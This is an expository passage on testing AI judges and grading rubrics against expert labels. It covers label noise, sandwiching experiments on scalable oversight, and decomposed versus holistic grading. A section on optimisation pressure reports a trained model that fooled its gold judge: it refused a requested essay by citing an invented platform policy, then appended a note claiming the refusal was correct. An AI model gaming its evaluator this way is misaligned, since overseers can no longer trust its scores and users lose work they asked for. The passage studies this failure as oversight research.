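Later outcomes are closest to what the client cares about. The firm could label a memo "sound" if the tenant who followed it got out of the lease. Outcomes take years to arrive, and luck affects them. Suppose tenants succeed 90% of the time after sound advice and 50% of the time after flawed advice, because some landlords don't enforce the condition on repairs and some tenants fix the roof anyway. If 124 of the 200 memos are sound and 76 are flawed, the firm would label about 12 sound memos "flawed" and 38 flawed ones "sound", so about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. The firm would also have no outcomes for memos it never sent, which are likely to include the worst.

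An outcome can also measure something other than what the experts were judging. For part of their data, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of nine questions, these recipients' ratings agreed better with the crowd workers' (a median kappa of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). By this standard, the crowd workers were the better judges. Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated both the recipients' and the crowd workers' ratings, making them look alike without real agreement. It is also possible that the experts judged whether a reply followed good practice, while the recipients judged whether it made them feel better. An experimenter has to decide which of these the grade should measure before choosing the label.

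### When the rubric under test produced the labels

The lease memo scored 6 out of 10 under the five-line rubric, but the senior lawyer gave it 2 when she graded it without the rubric. If the firm instead had her fill in the rubric and recorded her total of 6 as the gold label, the layperson who also arrived at 6 using the rubric would appear perfectly accurate. Their agreement would show that the layperson follows the rubric the way a lawyer does, but not that the rubric measures the quality of the advice.

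The error can be large. Suppose the rubric had no line on repairs, and the only flaw in 30 of the 200 memos concerned repairs. The lawyer and the layperson would both pass all 30 when applying the rubric. The layperson's 30 verdicts would count as correct against labels the lawyer made with the rubric but as mistakes against the lawyer's free judgement, a difference of 15 percentage points in accuracy.

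Each physician verdict in HealthBench is, by design, a judgment of whether a response meets a stated criterion. The verdicts are suitable labels for testing whether a model applies the criteria as physicians do, but they can't show whether meeting the criteria makes a response good medical advice.

For the business benchmark, Patel and colleagues generated each rubric from the instructor's solution and also gave that solution to the model judge. To check the results, they had annotators write their own rubrics and grade the responses before seeing the automated ones. At that stage, 40% of the human scores were within ten points of the automated score, and the rank correlation was 0.54. The annotators then saw the automated rubrics and grades, and rated 100% of the rubrics and 96% of the grades acceptable or mainly acceptable. People will evidently accept grades they would not have given,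 so approval after the fact is a much weaker test than independent agreement. Even the blind scores were not fully independent, because the annotators also worked from the instructor's solution. Both they and the model judge could therefore mark down a good answer that took a different approach.

The remedy is to have experts who did not write the rubric grade the work before they see the rubric. Experts without shared criteria tend to disagree more, as the business annotators did, so a firm that wants labels independent of its rubric may need more experts per memo than one that only wants to test whether people follow the rubric.

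Constructed labels can be circular too. If the experimenter makes the flawed memos by removing one rubric item from each, the rubric will cover every flaw in the test. Someone who has not seen the rubric should choose which flaws to introduce.

### What random errors in the labels do

Suppose 10% of the gold labels are wrong, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's. There are only two possible verdicts, so the judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If the judge's true accuracy is *a*, then

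observed accuracy = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*.

A perfect judge would score 90%. If the law firm's figures of 62%, 74% and 82% were true accuracies, it would observe the following:

| | True | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided layperson | 62% | 59.6% |
| Layperson with the rubric | 74% | 69.2% |
| Second lawyer | 82% | 75.6% |
| Gain from the rubric | 12 points | 9.6 points |
| Expert gap | 20 points | 16 points |
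| Share of the gap recovered | 60% | 60% |

Subtracting one accuracy from another removes the 0.1, and the division cancels the 0.8. The same happens at any error rate below 50%, so these errors shrink the measured gain but not the share. The smaller gain is harder to distinguish from chance, and the firm would need roughly 1.6 times as many memos to measure it equally well.

The label errors cancel only if the ceiling is a real expert's accuracy, measured against the same labels. If the ceiling were 100%, the share would drop from 32% to 24% (9.6/40.4), because nobody can reach 100% against labels that are partly wrong.

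In practice, the firm would have measured its 62%, 74% and 82% against imperfect labels. It can estimate the labels' error rate from how often its two lawyers agree. If both are right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 82% implies that each is right 90% of the time. Correcting the measured accuracies for this error rate gives true accuracies of 65%, 80% and 90%. The gain is 15 points out of a gap of 25, which is again 60%.

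### When the judge and the labels share an error

This no longer holds if the judge tends to be wrong on the same memos as the labels. Suppose the senior lawyer wrongly believes that a certain type of repair clause is unenforceable, so she mislabels 20 of the 200 memos and writes the same mistake into the rubric. With the rubric, the layperson is actually right on 148 memos, or 74%, but repeats her mistake on all 20, and so matches her labels on 168, or 84%. If the unaided layperson and the second lawyer don't share the mistake, their observed accuracies are still 59.6% and 75.6%. The rubric then appears to close 153% of the gap (24.4 points out of 16), when it really closes 60%.

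The bias can also go the other way. If the second lawyer holds the same mistaken belief but the rubric doesn't contain it, the second lawyer matches the labels on 92% of memos. The gap then appears to be 32.4 points, the gain 9.6 points, and the share only 30%. Adding memos doesn't help in either case, because the mistake recurs in every new batch. The same bias can arise with model judges when a related model helped to make the labels.

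Label errors concentrated in some cases can distort the share even if nobody makes the same mistakes. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones, although part of this pattern arises because the study measured quality using the same verdicts. Suppose half of the 200 memos are clear cases with perfect labels, and 20% of the labels on the borderline half are wrong, so that 10% are wrong overall, as before. If the rubric's 24 extra correct verdicts are all on borderline memos, its net gain measured against the labels will be only 14.4 on average. If the second lawyer's 40 extra correct verdicts are 16 on clear memos and 24 on borderline ones, the measured gain will average 30.4. The share then appears to be 47% instead of 60%.

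### Comparing a judge with experts who disagree

A majority verdict doesn't show how much the experts differed. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose keeping every expert's grade and testing whether a model judge agrees with the group at least as well as its members do. The method needs at least three experts and between 50 and 100 items.

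Suppose lawyers A, B and C grade a memo 3, 2 and 7, and the model judge grades it 4. The test sets aside one lawyer at a time. With C set aside, it measures how far the judge's grade and C's grade each are from A's and B's. The root-mean-square distance is about 1.6 for the judge and 4.5 for C, so the judge does better than C on this memo. Repeating this over all the memos gives the proportion on which the judge does at least as well as C and the proportion on which C does at least as well as the judge, with ties counted in both.

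The judge beats C if

judge's proportion > C's proportion − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a model's grades are cheaper than a lawyer's, so a slightly worse judge may still be worth using. The test repeats the comparison for A and B, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts, which means two of the three lawyers.

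Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. They also suggest averaging a judge's proportions across the experts to compare judges. The firm could compare a judge's average with and without the rubric. This would show whether the rubric brought the judge closer to the panel, but not what share of the expert gap it closed.

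A judge can pass and still give wrong grades. On the memo above, the judge's 4 is the average of the three lawyers' grades, and it beats each lawyer's grade when that lawyer is set aside. If only B noticed the clause about repairs, the correct grade is 2, and the judge beat the lawyers by giving a grade between theirs.

Law firms rarely have three lawyers with time to grade the same hundred memos. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require the same experts to grade every item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a few human grades for each, replaces one grade per item with the model's, and measures whether the panel's agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. For example, if the human panel's agreement is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44.

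Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed the test in 35.3% of the 201 combinations tried. The rate rose to 47.3% when the best of several prompting methods was used for each combination, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement between the humans is at least 0.2, because below that they share too little judgement for a model to match. Even when agreement is high, a model can pass by repeating the humans' mistakes. For example, if every lawyer on the panel skips the schedules, a judge that also skips them will pass.

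## Experiments in which non-experts supervise and experts check

The law firm can test a layperson on memos that its lawyers have already graded, but it wants the layperson to grade memos that no lawyer will read. Sandwiching imitates the second situation by having non-experts supervise a more knowledgeable model without help from experts, who only check the result afterwards. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (2021). Bowman, Hyun and colleagues worked it out in detail and made a first attempt at it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

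### Three roles and two loops

Sandwiching gets its name from the model's position between non-experts and experts. The model has most of the knowledge the task needs but doesn't reliably use it well. The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith to do it well, but they lack some of the knowledge. The experts have both the knowledge and the good faith, so their supervision is the best available.

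As an example, Cotra asks whether a group of people without medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical textbook. The model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor could read, along with debunked studies and bad advice from social media.

The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts prompt or train the model, look at its output and try again until they are convinced it performs well. Experts then review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers change the supervision technique based on the experts' review and run the inner loop again. They finish when they can say whether any technique of this type is good enough, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

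Experts stay out of the inner loop because the technique is meant for models that know more than any expert, when nobody will be able to tell the supervisors that they have gone wrong. The non-experts also have to decide when to stop, and they may be convinced too early. If a lawyer corrected them halfway through, the experiment would no longer test that decision. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that non-experts can carry out correctly on the first attempt, with no feedback from the outer loop. Expertise still influences the technique through the outer loop, because researchers use the lawyers' verdicts to revise it. If they revise it ten times against the same verdicts, it may fit those particular memos, so the final test needs new memos.

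The ban on expert help also covers written materials, so a layperson who uses the senior lawyer's rubric is getting expert help. Strictly speaking, sandwiching allows only rubrics that the non-experts or the model wrote. An experiment with the lawyer's rubric is still worth running, but it measures how well one person can pass expertise to another through a rubric.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that range from high-school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters. Five people worked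 on each task, and each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

By the recovery formula, individuals using the assistant closed 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The ceilings are rough, since the MMLU ceiling is a guess at how a committee of experts would do and the QuALITY ceiling comes from people without a time limit. The QuALITY participants lacked time rather than expertise. Copying the model's best answers, without any supervision, would have closed 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY.

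Several choices make the result look better than it might be in real use. The team dropped one participant from each group for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because the design required non-experts. This also removed the participants the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could tell which ways of questioning the assistant worked. They don't seem to have learned much from this, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

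The assistant also made people overconfident. When the group's combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

Participants said they had learned to break the questions up. They asked the assistant about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, cleared the conversation in between, and asked for facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained the transcripts and, in *Confirmation bias*, gave a less favorable explanation for MMLU than these accounts of decomposition suggest. According to the conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none.

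Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so these figures don't show that questioning the assistant did any harm. They fit a simple strategy of answering what one knows and copying the assistant on the rest. Someone who knows 43 of 100 answers and guesses among four choices on the other 57 gets about 57 right, which was the unaided score. If the same person copies the model on those 57 questions, and the model gets 57.2% of them right (its score with a plain prompt), the total is about 76, close to the participants' 75.4%. This assumes that the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on the rest, which probably overestimates its accuracy. Still, participants may have needed very little critical judgement to reach their MMLU score.

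QuALITY is better evidence of supervision because participants could check the assistant's quotations themselves. They asked the assistant to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY.

### Two attempts to do better than trusting the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with participants who knew little about the subjects being tested. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. In both experiments, the model's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants knew that it was usually right but not always.

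In Study 1, 192 people answered four questions each, and GPT-3.5's direct answer was right on three of the four. Participants first gave a probability for each option, then questioned GPT-3.5 freely, then gave a final probability. The instructions included the techniques that had seemed to help Bowman and colleagues' participants. Half of the people also read two arguments from GPT-3.5, one for each answer.

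Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the planned analysis found no reliable benefit from the arguments. The arguments seemed to help on questions the model itself got wrong, but that comparison was unplanned and needs to be replicated.

The participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions (38%) where the model's direct answer was wrong, so they did not simply accept its answers. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they missed about 100 of the 576 questions (18%) where it was right. They therefore abandoned wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones and still did worse than the model. When a model is right three times out of four, a judge has to abandon its wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right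 ones to beat it. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the rate has to be more than nine times as high. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one would be harder to improve on.

Not all of the 72 successes were good supervision. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant noticed that the model had contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. If a model's answers were wrong but consistent, participants would have no contradictions to notice.

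In Study 2, 106 freelancers in the UK had more time and could use outside sources. They worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools before giving a final probability. Half of the participants also received, for each answer, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it. For a translation into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two words that differed between the options. These questions are close to a model-written checklist, but they came with no rule for combining the findings.

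The group with the checklist was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, and neither did better than accepting GPT-4's answers. Among the 67 people in the first wave, the checklist group did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave, who received a bonus for each correct answer and explicit permission to research for longer. The waves differed in several ways, and the second was small, so it's hard to say whether the checklist ever lowered accuracy.

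Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. This group was very small and not randomly assigned, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the model's answer pulled both strong and weak researchers towards the model's own score of 75%.

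### What the participants did wrong

Doing research made participants in Study 2 more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their notes suggest that this was because many treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who found nothing disputing a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another found the legal question too hard and leaned towards the AI because it was usually right.

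Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of it may have been reasonable inference from the wrong evidence. A layperson who checks the notice period and deadline in the lease memo and finds both correct has some reason to trust the memo more, but neither fact is relevant to the missing clause about repairs.

The checklist often failed to direct people to the facts that mattered. Experts reviewed its suggestions for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. They judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants with the checklist moved towards wrong answers just as much as those without it, but moved less towards right ones.

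The team also tried to automate the decomposition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split questions and answers into single facts, a search-based system labelled each fact supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and Claude combined the labels into a verdict. This did no better than asking a model the original question.

These results count against two simple kinds of help on questions with two possible answers. They don't rule out a rubric written by someone who knows where judges are likely to go wrong, but they make simply trusting the model the baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any protocol had beaten plain consultation with a frontier model that gives its own best answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but the adviser was set up to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so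 trusting it was a poor strategy.

### Breaking a non-expert's decisions into small steps

Zhou and colleagues applied decomposition before there was any software to check. Their system builds a software specification from a non-expert's answers to small questions. It first turns a vague request for a website into a tree of topics. At each end point of the tree, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each answer, the system records the preference and revises the rest of the tree to fit.

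For the test, the team reconstructed specifications from 37 real websites and treated them as what the users wanted. The score is the percentage of individual requirements in the original that the new specification meets:

| Model | No user involved | Ordinary chat | Tree of small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

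Claude and Gemini wrote worse specifications in ordinary chat with the user than when they worked alone. Gemini's gain is therefore 19.5 points over ordinary chat but only 9 points over the model working alone. Measured against the model working alone, Claude's gain is only 2 points, while GPT-5's is much larger at 19. The runs without a user also used the companies' own coding tools, so they differed from the chat runs in more than the absence of a user.

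The experiment uses the roles from sandwiching, but models filled most of them. A Qwen model acted as the expert and checked each requirement. DeepSeek-R1 acted as the non-expert, but its prompt contained the full target specification, so it only had to answer questions about it. The scores therefore measure how well small questions draw out an existing intention. They don't measure whether the questions help someone who doesn't know what a good answer looks like, such as the layperson with the lease memo. The team also hired one real non-expert for ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

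Zhou and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately. For the websites' core functions, asking questions in a fixed format produced a gain of 4.7%. When the system also carried each answer forward through the tree, the gain rose to 11.7%, even though a small model did the updates. Much of the benefit seems to have come from how the system combined the answers, rather than from how easy the questions were.

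### A sandwiching test of a rubric

None of these experiments gave non-experts a rubric and compared the ways of using it. A test that did would need six conditions. Suppose the law firm adds a stronger model as adviser to its earlier comparison and gets these results:

| Condition | What the judge works with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | The memo and the lease | 62% |
| Judge with model advice | The same, plus the adviser's verdict and reasons | 71% |
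| Rubric applied holistically | The same as unaided, plus the rubric, for one overall verdict | 71% |
| Rubric applied item by item | The same rubric, with a verdict on each criterion and a fixed rule | 74% |
| Model alone | No human judge; the adviser's own verdict counts | 73% |
| Expert | The memo and the lease | 82% |

As in the earlier example, the information in the rubric closes 9 points of the 20-point gap to expert accuracy, and grading item by item closes another 3. Only those 3 points are evidence that decomposition helps.

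Judges who saw the adviser's advice did 2 points worse than the adviser itself, so their own contribution was negative, as in Study 1. Item-by-item grading recovered 60% of the expert gap, but copying the adviser would have recovered 55% and taken no time. If both rubric conditions had scored below 73%, the firm would do better to use the model's verdicts directly, at least as long as it trusts the model.

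For a strict test, the adviser should also write the rubric, using only the lease, before it sees any memo. The advice and the rubric then come from the same source, so a difference between those conditions reflects the form of the help more than the knowledge behind it. A separate pair of conditions can test a rubric written by a senior lawyer, who should not also supply the gold labels. The same design can test written critiques in place of the rubric.

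Every judge, including the expert, should have the same time per memo, say fifteen minutes. Otherwise the gap between expert and non-expert judges reflects time as well as expertise, as it did on QuALITY. Reading the advice or the rubric counts toward the fifteen minutes, so an unaided judge can spend the full time on the lease.

All conditions should use the same memos but different people, assigned at random, because a layperson can't unlearn what they learned about repairs from a rubric before grading unaided. Judges should also give a probability before and after they receive help, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did, so that the firm can see whether help made them more confident in wrong verdicts. The firm should report results separately for the memos that the adviser misjudged, because a good overall score can hide failure on those memos.

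The clearest evidence against decomposition would be that judges do no better when they grade item by item than when they use the same rubric to give one overall verdict. To be convincing, the test would have to be large enough to detect a worthwhile difference. By the earlier calculation, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,300 memos. It would also count against decomposition if the gain disappeared when holistic judges had to use their full fifteen minutes, since this would suggest that item-by-item grading had only made people work longer.

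### Why some of the work should be optimised to please the judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary memos can still fail when someone uses its scores to choose drafts or train a model. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts of a memo and the firm keeps the one the judge scores highest. The drafts' true quality has a standard deviation of one point. The judge's errors also have a standard deviation of one point, average zero and are independent of quality, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. If quality and error are normally distributed, the highest of 16 scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations, or 2.5 points, above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average the winning draft is only 1.25 points better than the mean, and the other 1.25 points of its score are error.

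Training a model against a judge puts far more pressure on the judge than picking from 16 drafts does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that pressure. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller models to reproduce its scores. They then trained other models to get high scores from the small judges, and had the gold judge score those models' outputs.

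The gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, and these rubrics raised other judges' agreement with it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an untrained Qwen3-14B judge improved from 41.7 to 60.9, and a judge already trained on the gold judge's scores improved from 87.8 to 89.7. But models trained against this judge with rubrics still learned to exploit it, getting high scores from it and much lower scores from the gold judge. Measuring agreement only on ordinary outputs would have shown the small improvement but not this failure.

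Models trained against small judges that reasoned before scoring, and had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning, also scored very well with the gold judge, but the team found that one model did so by tricking it. Asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to become successful, the model refused, citing an invented platform policy against such essays. It then marked the end of its reply and added a note that the refusal had been correct. The model used this strategy consistently across the 100 examples the team inspected, and rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it from working. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same small model beat the baseline system about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

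If gpt-oss-120b had played the expert in a sandwiching experiment, this would have counted as near-perfect supervision. A layperson would have noticed immediately that there was no essay. People have other weaknesses, such as trusting fluent, well-organised writing, which is how the lease memo got its 8. Human experts therefore need to provide the gold labels for optimised work, and the firm should read a sample of the highest-scoring outputs itself.

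Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found a similar limit when a strong Claude model served as the expert and a weaker model did the grading. They trained the weaker model on its own grades, then measured its improvement, as judged by the expert, as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. For short stories, this share was 8% without rubrics and as much as 35% with rubrics based on the expert's feedback. For plans of alignment research, it was 39% without rubrics and about 35% with them. These percentages measure the quality of the trained model's work rather than the accuracy of its grading, so they are not shares of the expert gap. Agreement between grader and expert fell during training, and rewriting the rubric with fresh expert feedback generally didn't restore it to its starting level.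 Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

The firm should therefore add a batch of optimised memos to its test. Laypeople can't grade thousands of drafts, but the firm can train a model to imitate their verdicts, generate many drafts per lease, and keep the ones that the model scores highest. It should do this separately for each way of judging. If it optimised every memo against the item-by-item rubric, only the rubric condition would have to judge memos optimised against it. A draft that does well against a rubric line such as "States every condition on the right to leave" might have a neat section headed "Conditions" that lists only four of the five. A draft that does well with holistic judges might just be longer and more confident.

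The ranking of the conditions could easily change between the two batches. Suppose item-by-item grading is three points better than holistic grading on ordinary memos but five points worse on memos optimised against it. The firm can still use the rubric to grade memos by junior lawyers who have never seen it, but should not use the scores to train a model or to pick the best of many drafts.

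## Holistic and decomposed grading by the same judge

A model judge can grade the same memo many times without remembering its earlier grades, so it is easier to compare holistic and decomposed grading using models than using laypeople. Several teams made this comparison in 2025 and 2026. Some found decomposed grading much better and others found it much worse, partly because they changed other things along with the grading method.

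### Longer prompts contain more guidance

Like the layperson's rubric, a decomposed prompt can help a model judge both by providing information and by splitting the grade into separate verdicts. Decomposed prompts are usually longer and more informative than the holistic prompts they replace, so a simple comparison counts the benefit of the extra guidance as a benefit of decomposition.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, give an idea of how much guidance can matter when the way of grading stays the same. They had GPT-4o score school essays on one trait at a time, such as organisation or word choice. On one set of essays, adding context and three graded examples to the word-choice rubric raised its agreement with human graders from 0.452 to 0.554. (The measure is Kendall's tau, which is roughly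 the proportion of essay pairs that the model and the humans rank the same way, minus the proportion they rank in opposite ways.)

More detailed guidance can also lower a judge's agreement with human graders. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared a short prompt, which only named the traits and the scale, with a long one that described what each score looks like. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge in the study, the long prompt raised agreement (weighted kappa) from 0.533 to 0.601 on essays that needed one overall score, but lowered it from 0.321 to 0.235 on essays that needed six trait scores. The researchers suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with each other.

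The two groups of essays came from different datasets, so a difference other than prompt length may explain the pattern. But if the pattern also holds within a single dataset, holistic grading works better with long prompts and decomposed grading with short ones, and a fair test would have to include both lengths.

At a minimum, it would keep the judge, the work and the guidance fixed, and record how much the judge writes.

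### Which side of the comparison to split

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, came close to such a test. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". A candidate that was right as far as it went but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. The judge worked in one of four ways, always in a single call:

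- It weighed correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together, with an instruction not to break the answer into claims (holistic).
- It listed the claims in the candidate and checked each one against the reference.
- It listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the candidate covered each one.
- It did both kinds of listing.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three public datasets and paired each question with two candidate answers. The first copied the reference answer word for word. For TruthfulQA, the second was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. For ASQA, whose questions can be read in several ways, the second answered only the first half of the readings. For QAMPARI, whose questions have lists as answers, it gave only the first half of the list.

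The table shows the percentage of correct labels. The last column gives the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) that GPT-4.1 read and wrote per call.

| Dataset | What the judge split | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Nothing (holistic) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 292 |
| | Candidate | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 285 |
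| | Reference | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 | – | 286 |
| | Both | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | – | 378 |
| ASQA | Nothing (holistic) | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 81.0 | 410 |
| | Candidate | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 | 475 |
| | Reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | – | 526 |
| | Both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 | – | 701 |
| QAMPARI | Nothing (holistic) | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 420 |
| | Candidate | 97.5 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 676 |
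| | Reference | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 | – | 701 |
| | Both | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 | – | 981 |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate was 7 to 16 points less accurate than holistic grading for all four judges, and it used more tokens. A judge that labelled every answer "supported" would score 50%, and the weaker judges came close to doing that. When splitting the candidate, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the half-answers as partial, and Gemini Flash Lite only 12.5%. When splitting the reference, they recognised 87% and 74.5%. Overall, splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate than holistic grading and used 28% to 29% more tokens.

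On QAMPARI, holistic grading was already almost perfect, and splitting the reference used 63% to 69% more tokens without improving accuracy. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate was at least as accurate as holistic grading for every judge and used slightly fewer tokens. The accuracy advantage was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6.

An ASQA question about when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge shows why. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, but the candidate gives only the first date. When Opus 4.6 split the candidate into claims, it labelled the answer fully supported because the one date in it was correct. The list included only claims the candidate made, so it left out the missing arch date. When Opus split the reference instead, the list included the arch date, and Opus labelled the answer partially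 supported.

The wrong answers in TruthfulQA contain false claims, which do show up in such a list. One question is which side of the road you have to drive on. The candidate answer is the right, while the reference answer is that it depends on the country. Opus called the candidate answer unsupported when it split it into claims, but partially supported when it graded holistically. Zhang's tentative explanation is that going claim by claim helps a judge notice contradictions.

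Asking the judge to consider omissions did not improve its score when it graded the candidate answer in parts. Zhang's holistic prompt mentioned completeness but the main prompt for splitting the answer did not, so Zhang also tried a splitting prompt that asked for it explicitly. On a small sample of ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 scored 78% with either splitting prompt, compared with 88% to 94% with three holistic prompts.

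The judge's output format also seems to matter. Zhang kept the holistic instructions but had the judge fill in the claim lists from the candidate-splitting prompt, without asking it to split anything. On 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 80% and GPT-4.1 from 72% to 62%, most of the way to their scores when splitting the candidate (78% and 58%). These drops amount to only four answers for Opus 4.6 and five for GPT-4.1.

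Splitting the candidate, here the lease memo, means listing its statements and checking each against the lease. The clause, the notice period and the deadline are all correct, so the memo passes. A rubric instead lists what a good memo should contain, so applying it is more like splitting the reference, and Zhang's results for that design are more relevant. However, Zhang's judges had a short, complete reference answer, whereas the layperson has a whole lease, most of which doesn't belong in the memo, so somebody who knows leases has to pick out the conditions that matter.

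*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) is a method for grading answers about legal documents. The judge splits the answer into separate assertions, then adds any important information the answer should have included, tagging it as missing. Without a reference answer, the judge still has to identify these omissions itself.

Splitting only the reference might let a complete answer with an added false claim pass, because the prompt doesn't cover anything the candidate says beyond the reference. Zhang's data could not reveal this weakness because none of the test answers was of this kind. Splitting both the reference and the candidate's answer should catch additions as well as omissions, but on ASQA it was less accurate than splitting the reference alone, and it used over 70% more tokens than holistic grading.

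### A looser standard reverses the order

Splitting the reference into claims scores high on ASQA partly because of how Zhang made the labels. An answer counted as partial if it lacked half of the reference's answers, and a judge that looks for each claim in the reference makes almost exactly that check.

Zhang then labelled 60 of the answers by hand, 20 from each dataset, and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine. All nine were ASQA answers that covered only part of the reference. For example, one question asked when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, and the candidate gave the correct date, 6 December 1865. The reference also covered the amendment's passage earlier that year, so the constructed label was "partially supported", but Zhang judged the answer fully supported.

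The table shows how many of the 60 labels each judge got right by either standard:

| Judge | Standard | Candidate split | Holistic | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| | Zhang's own | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| | Zhang's own | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| | Zhang's own | 55 | 53 | 52 |

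By Zhang's own standard, the best design becomes the worst for every judge. Splitting the candidate and holistic grading differ by only one or two answers, and Zhang was the only annotator and may have known the judges' verdicts. But the reversal is to be expected, because a judge that is good at spotting omissions scores lower when omissions don't count.

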